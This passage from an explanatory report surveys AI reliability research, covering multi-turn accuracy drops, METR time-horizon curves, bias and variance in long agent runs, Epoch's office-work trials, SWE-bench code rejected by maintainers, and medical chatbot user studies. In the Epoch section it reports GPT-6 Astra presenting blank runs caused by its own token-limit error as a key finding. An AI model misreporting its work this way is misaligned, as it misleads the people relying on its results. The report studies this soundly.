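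Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the instruction was split up, the gap remained around 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Small differences in an early reply probably changed the rest of the conversation, much as they do in an agent's run.

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

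In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at temperature zero. Splitting the instruction lowered scores by 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' original results, but the two tests differ, so comparing Luna with that older figure would exaggerate the progress. Within the newer test, Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

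To find out whether models were misled by their own earlier replies, Li and colleagues replaced all of them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write their final answers again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but many individual results changed. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures. The replacement helped on tasks that require calling software functions and hurt on programming tasks, where earlier drafts may be useful. Some of the changes were probably due to chance. In a related experiment that replaced one reply at a time, only 43 of 60 selected replacements had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

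Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that performance drops in multi-turn conversations because the model takes a request to mean something different from what the user means. They report a method that greatly reduces the drop. Their explanation fits the gains that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues got from clearer instructions.

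### Whether artificial tests exaggerate the problem

These results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, because few people put stray quotation marks around a question or reveal a maths problem one clause at a time. Some of the largest drops in accuracy also came from combining changes. In *Brittlebench*, certain pairs of changes cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to 45%.

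The objection is weaker for typos, which are common in real requests. Laban and colleagues answer it for split requests by varying the number of pieces, and they found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the instruction came in just two. They accept that their simulated conversations are not representative, but they expect losses in real conversations to be larger, because the simulated users always supplied everything the task required and rarely did anything unexpected. This is plausible but unproven, and real users can also notice that a model has misunderstood them and correct it, which the simulated users were not designed to do.

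*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-up questions. An automatic judge gave GPT-5's answers an average of 75.2 out of 100 for the first question and 59.0 for the next. So the decline isn't limited to simulated users, but this test can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the possibility that follow-up questions are harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found losses in systems that search for documents before answering. Part of the loss arose because splitting a question changed which documents the search found.

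People are sensitive to wording too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem raised or lowered the accuracy of both people and language models.

### Whether people can predict where a model will fail

Failures seem most arbitrary when they happen on tasks that people find easy. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of easy questions on which models never failed. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on five kinds of question, including addition, anagrams and geography. Each kind had 15 natural phrasings, and the researchers rated every question by the percentage of people they expected to get it wrong.

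Models did worse on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty partly predicted where they would fail. But almost no model had a range of difficulty in which its answers could be trusted. The exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on easy science questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. Models trained to follow instructions were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided answering.

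*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad questions or wrong answer keys caused most of the apparent errors on most of the simple tests it examined. Even after the researchers cleaned the tests, almost every model made mistakes on almost every one. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image.

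Uneven performance matters because people decide what to use a model for by generalising from what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of such generalisations. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. People who see a model answer some hard questions well may trust it with others that it gets wrong.

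More recent studies find only a partial overlap between the problems that are hard for people and those that are hard for AI models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. People got 82.5% right on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it failed. R1 therefore tended to fail on problems that people also found hard, but many users would still have seen it fail at something they could do themselves.

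The overlap between what people and models find hard varies with the model and the task. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), four small reasoning models tended to do worse on the deliberately confusing code that people found hard, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For models without reasoning training, the correlation was close to zero. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong, and the researchers could not find a single reason for this.

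People may still be better than models at judging which of the models' answers are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments. Human ratings of difficulty distinguished the predictions that were likely to be right from those that weren't, but the models' own ratings were poor at this. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar weakness on graduate economics exam problems. Adding a red herring to a problem lowered models' accuracy by about 13 points on average, and accuracy fell most on the problems the models had rated as easy.

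## Studies of how failure depends on task length

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Over 1,000 steps, its chance of making no mistakes falls to about one in 23,000. To complete 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

These figures assume that a single mistake ruins the task, but agents can often correct mistakes, for instance by running a test and editing the code again. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an unnoticed mistake may lead to others. Counting steps is therefore not enough to predict how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer, and researchers have tried to measure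 this directly.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the best-known measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The task set it introduced in January 2026, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest less than 30 hours.

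METR paid professionals to do the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Where it had no valid times, it used an expert's estimate. Agents then attempted each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program scored each run as a success or a failure.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

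p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The slope β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

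### Current horizons and METR's warnings

On METR's January 2026 tasks, the 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with new tasks, including some that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in 2025, was seven months.

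Models did worse when success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A horizon of a week doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as a recent hire, and someone who already knows the code would often be much faster. Most of the tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people graded the work as a whole. It expects horizons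 to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

METR doesn't count a long list of short tasks as a long task. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A long task might be debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

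The longest horizons are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but the update's full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

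### What a 50% success rate consists of

A 50% success rate can combine random and systematic failures, and METR found both in GPT-5. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's estimated horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Chance is unlikely to have produced this pattern. If every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six runs. GPT-5 may still be able to complete some of the tasks it failed every time.

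*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found, on a larger scale and across 26 models, that two tasks of the same length can be very different for an agent. If a task's length determined an agent's chance of success and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Claude Opus 4.6 had more mixed results on the longest tasks. Cotra writes that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved four reliably and ten only some of the time, and never solved the other five.

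### Constant and falling hazard rates

In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the explanation for falling success is as simple as possible: the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. If it never changes, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

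p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This would happen if a long task were a chain of small ones and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Ord took the reasonable fit with METR's data as indirect evidence that tasks do work this way and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

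People's results in METR's data didn't fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate at 12 hours would be about 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better than AI systems at correcting failed parts of a task, or that the average might combine people of very different ability.

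Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data in January 2026 with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer a run has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

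In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that the hazard rate was probably not constant. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model, and put the typical value at about 0.6. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The curves give similar predictions near the 50% horizon but very different ones at high success rates. The table compares their predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. It uses a slope of 1 for METR's curve, which matches the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

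| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 6.1 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds |

A falling hazard rate makes the 99% horizon shorter because all three curves pass through 50% at ten hours. If failures are rarer late in a task, more of them have to come early. The same agent does better on very long tasks, with a 20% chance of completing a 40-hour task on the Weibull curve, compared with 6% if the hazard rate is constant.

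A falling failure rate could also come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and its hazard rate within each task never changes. It would fail 28% of tasks in the first hour. Of the runs still going after eight hours, it would fail only 7% in the ninth, because nearly all the remaining tasks would be easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and GPT-5's results make it plausible because they show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty.

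These curves also do not reliably show what happens during a run, because METR's data give only the final result of each run, not the moment it went wrong, and the curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Hamilton points out that longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the effects of length and difficulty cannot be separated in the available data.

### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

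Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's for 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. A combined analysis slightly favoured METR's curve. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizon is "deeply uncertain".

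To tell the curves apart, researchers would need many results on tasks that agents almost always complete. Hamilton estimates that this would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 reasonably independent tasks if the failure rates are around 0.01%. By the rule of three, demonstrating even a 99% success rate takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, and METR had 228 tasks of all lengths. METR gives this as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to measure how long humans take, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

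Even a few failures on easy tasks distort the published horizons. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the original fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR had no tasks over 30 hours to check whether the curve fell too slowly.

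METR also tried a curve in which the success rate never rises above 99.5%, assuming that an agent will occasionally fail at any task. If that is right, an agent can't complete even the shortest tasks 99.9% of the time, and the bottom row of the table above is meaningless. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable curves, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of two.

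METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. In its first study, they doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. Hamilton's results offer some support, since more capable models had lower hazard rates but much the same k. METR also found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. This offers some support too, because all the horizons grow in proportion if every model has the same slope.

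Individual models fit the pattern less closely. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter of its 50% horizon. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's ratio rises to about a fifth, so much of the difference between the two models may come from how METR fitted the curves.

Even if METR is right about how fast time horizons are growing, the 99% horizon could be far behind the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given task length about 22 months after the 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant, and about three years after it if success rates follow a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

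Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt all of these smooth curves. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person, instead of assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall, but it barely changed between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both improvements look the same on METR's chart.

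On two of the three curves in the table, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon inside this flat stretch. If success hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, a tiny error in the measured success rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than their baseline, a version of METR's curve with a shared slope, on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the two sets of curves nearly coincided for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay close to a straight line beyond the longest tasks in the data, which took about 30 hours.

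The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, and correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction, because METR's averages leave out people who failed. Accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon.

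### Bias and variance in long tasks

METR's curves describe how often agents fail on longer tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures also become less consistent. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

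The calculation is simplest for SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, where the researchers recorded whether the model's code passed each automatic check. If the code passes a check with probability p, the bias part of the error is (1 − p)², the variance part is p(1 − p), and the total is 1 − p, so the share due to variance is p. A check that the code never passes adds only bias, while one that it passes 99% of the time adds an error of just 0.01, 99% of which is variance.

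The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models, all since superseded. Besides SWE-bench, the researchers tested them on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and on questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They ran each question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so the variance there reflects both sensitivity to the input and random word choice.

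In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To test whether this was because models reason for longer on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each science question and programming task into a longer and a shorter half. Average accuracy hardly differed between the halves, but errors were considerably less consistent in the longer one.

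Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the share of error due to variance. So length itself may not make errors inconsistent. A run may become long because the model is unsure or has started on a wrong approach.

Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions as the models got bigger. On the hardest questions, its share stayed about the same or rose, although that trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as the models got bigger, but on hard questions bias fell faster.

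Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly in training, because these would produce consistent errors.

### Disputes over the bias and variance study

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence", which the researchers originally used without "error" in front of it. The word ordinarily suggests that a model is confused or works against itself, but the measure describes only how a model's errors divide between bias and variance, not how many it makes. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose rare errors vary scores as highly incoherent. Under the programming formula, as a model's success rate on a check rises from 50% to 99%, the share of its error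 that comes from variance also rises from 50% to 99%, even though the model has become far more reliable.

Hägele and colleagues accepted that the name had caused confusion. In their revised summary, they use the term "error incoherence" and say they are measuring what errors look like, not how often they occur.

This objection doesn't undermine the main finding about length. Harder programming tasks usually have lower success rates, which by itself would reduce the share of variance, but the researchers found that the share rose.

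A second dispute concerned the emphasis on larger models. Critics pointed out that error-incoherence fell or stayed about the same as models grew in most of the experiments on size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The researchers answered that error-incoherence had a complex relationship with size but an extremely robust one with length. In their revised summary, they describe the effect of size as inconsistent, which fits the results better than the paper's heading that larger systems are "sometimes more incoherent".

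Critics also doubted that small errors on exam questions could predict how a much more powerful system would misbehave. A small model that consistently gives a wrong answer usually lacks the knowledge to do better, which is different from having the wrong goal. The researchers replied that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that they trust such measurements more than thought experiments. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but none of these experiments included a model with a hidden goal of its own.

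The hardest objection to answer is that when long runs of a question end in more varied answers than short runs, the question itself may be the cause. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can. Long runs would then end in more varied answers whichever model was answering. Comparing runs of equal accuracy doesn't rule this out. The link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors is well supported, but the experiments don't establish that the reasoning causes the inconsistency.

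### Whether agents recover from their own mistakes

Compounding errors do the most damage when agents build on their mistakes instead of correcting them. Hägele and colleagues tested a very simple version of this by training small neural networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In training, each network always predicted the next move from a correct position. In the test, it continued from wherever its previous move had taken it, so an early error could lead it to positions unlike those it was trained on.

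Variance made up a larger share of the error with each step, for networks of every size. The smaller networks eventually lost the path and stalled, and their variance stopped growing. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but variance made up more of their remaining error because they had learned where to go faster than they had learned to get there consistently. The networks had no way to check their work or start again, so these results show how errors accumulate without correction but provide little evidence about agents that can run tests.

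Li and colleagues' experiment with split instructions is closer to normal use and suggests that models sometimes build on their own mistakes, although chance may explain part of the result. But Lee found that successful and failed runs look alike up to the halfway point. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents make most of their fatal mistakes early, unless those mistakes don't affect which tools they use.

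Models also recover from errors, as Claude often did during Anthropic's server bugs. Hägele and colleagues think that larger reasoning budgets make errors more consistent because models have more chances to go back and correct themselves, but they did not test this explanation.

Hamilton attributes people's lower k to better error correction. If so, people should have an advantage on tasks much longer than their 50% horizon. If a person and an agent both have a ten-hour horizon, the Weibull curves predict that the person will complete a 40-hour task 31% of the time and the agent 20%. But the figures for people combine individuals of different ability, which would lower k even if nobody corrected their errors.

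Recovery also depends on whether the agent can undo its actions. An agent can restore an earlier version of a file and try again, but it can't take back an email or a payment. Averaging several attempts, which reduced variance in the study by Hägele and colleagues, is rarely possible when each attempt changes something in the world.

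## Trials that compare test scores with performance in use

A system can do well on a test and then perform poorly in use for several reasons. The test may not measure what people need. The people who use the system, or the way they organise their work, may change the result. Or the system may be erratic, handling a request well one day and badly the next. These problems can look alike from outside, but only an erratic system fails intermittently. Making a model more consistent won't help if the test measured the wrong thing, or if users leave out much of the information the model needs.

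### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested six models on its own employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. It received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

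Epoch scored the models' results against checklists of what it expects from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

Epoch would have rejected any of this work or asked for changes if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% checklist score is not a success rate. A model can meet most of the items and still finish no tasks, because finishing a task requires meeting every item. If a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each item on a ten-item checklist, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. With a 95% chance per item, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. The number of tasks that Epoch can hand over could therefore rise quite suddenly as checklist scores approach 100%.

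Some of the failures were errors of judgement that a person might easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a chart crammed with information, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

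Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues note that standard tests tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty level. The game has rules and a clear win or loss, whereas the model in the pilot experiment got no signal that its token limit was wrong. Much of the gap at Epoch therefore seems to come from what ordinary tests leave out.

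The 65% average also excludes some work that models do well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks lowers the average. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so the scores cannot show whether it would repeat its mistakes.

AI systems have improved substantially since the first of these trials. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how one researcher tried in February 2026 to hand over some real work to the best agents of the time, which failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

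AI systems are also improving quickly at freelance work but still fail at most of it. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid online projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%.

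### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can run automatic tests on the same code that human reviewers judge. METR made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a program, and merging it into main means accepting it into the official version.

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The models ranged from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and included GPT-5.

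Reviewers can be inconsistent too. METR therefore mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had originally accepted, without telling the maintainers where any of the changes came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

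On average, about 56% of the models' code changes passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers accepted only about 21%. Adjusting for the maintainers' strictness raises the acceptance rate to about 31%, and METR puts the adjusted gap between the two rates at 24 percentage points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as they reject good human code.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or did not solve the original problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected changes had passed the tests and failed only on quality. Small complaints about style don't explain the whole gap between test scores and acceptance. When METR also counted every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way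 to being acceptable, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

The main cause is that the automatic tests measure less than the maintainers require. Rerunning the tests on the same code would produce the same pass, and a maintainer who cared about the project's conventions would raise the same objection. But the 68% figure shows that maintainers' decisions also involve some randomness. If an agent submits equally good code twice, one maintainer may accept it and another may reject it, and the agent's user may conclude that the agent is erratic.

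METR's comparison was also harder on the agents than ordinary work would be, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The comparison was easier on the agents in one respect, because the maintainers ignored their usual rule that a change should come with its own tests.

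The choice of grader greatly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes when automatic tests graded the work and eight minutes when the maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but METR's data don't settle the question. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores on the automatic tests, though the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a much larger margin of error. An earlier METR comparison doesn't settle the question either, because it covered only one model and METR's own staff did the reviewing. Its 18 tasks were also much harder, with human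 solutions that averaged over 500 lines of changes, compared with about 17 here.

Automatic tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for this by asking maintainers to review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, who found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that false passes were much more common than false failures on SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests.

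### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots did much better alone than with people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms.

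The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two scenarios. Some consulted one of three chatbots, all since superseded. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone had to choose a response and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

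The chatbots were good at naming conditions when they received the full text of a scenario. They did so less often in conversation:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants' final answers were even worse. People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people without one. They chose the right response in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the group without a chatbot, while the models alone had averaged 56.3%.

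The first loss came partly from people giving the chatbot incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a good answer at first and then added wrong suggestions as more details arrived, much like the models that Laban and colleagues tested with split instructions.

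The second loss came after the chatbot answered. It suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, 39% of them relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A doctor would have known which symptoms to ask about and which suggestions to discard.

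The scoring may exaggerate this gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. A model working alone may have named more conditions than the participants did. Scores for choosing a response don't have this problem because the task required exactly one choice. On that measure, the models' advantage over the people using them was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 60 for naming conditions.

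Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. The three models usually passed the relevant questions from medical licensing exams, and in several cases they scored more than 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded on the matching scenario. Tests in which a language model played the patient weren't much better at predicting the results. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

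The participants were not ill, and someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it more carefully or less carefully than they did. Newer models may also generate better questions. Bean and colleagues expect these models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users will benefit.

Tests on written cases can't show how well a chatbot works with real patients. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 cases written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found significant limitations in how it judged the urgency of acute problems. Such a study can expose bad advice, but it doesn't show what happens when a patient forgets to mention a symptom. It can also make a chatbot look worse than it is if the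 format prevents the chatbot from asking questions.

### A sepsis alarm and a mammography program

Hospitals found such gaps before chatbots were widely used. Epic, which makes patient-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested the program on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

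For its sepsis prediction program, Epic had reported a discrimination score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alarm setting they examined, the program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

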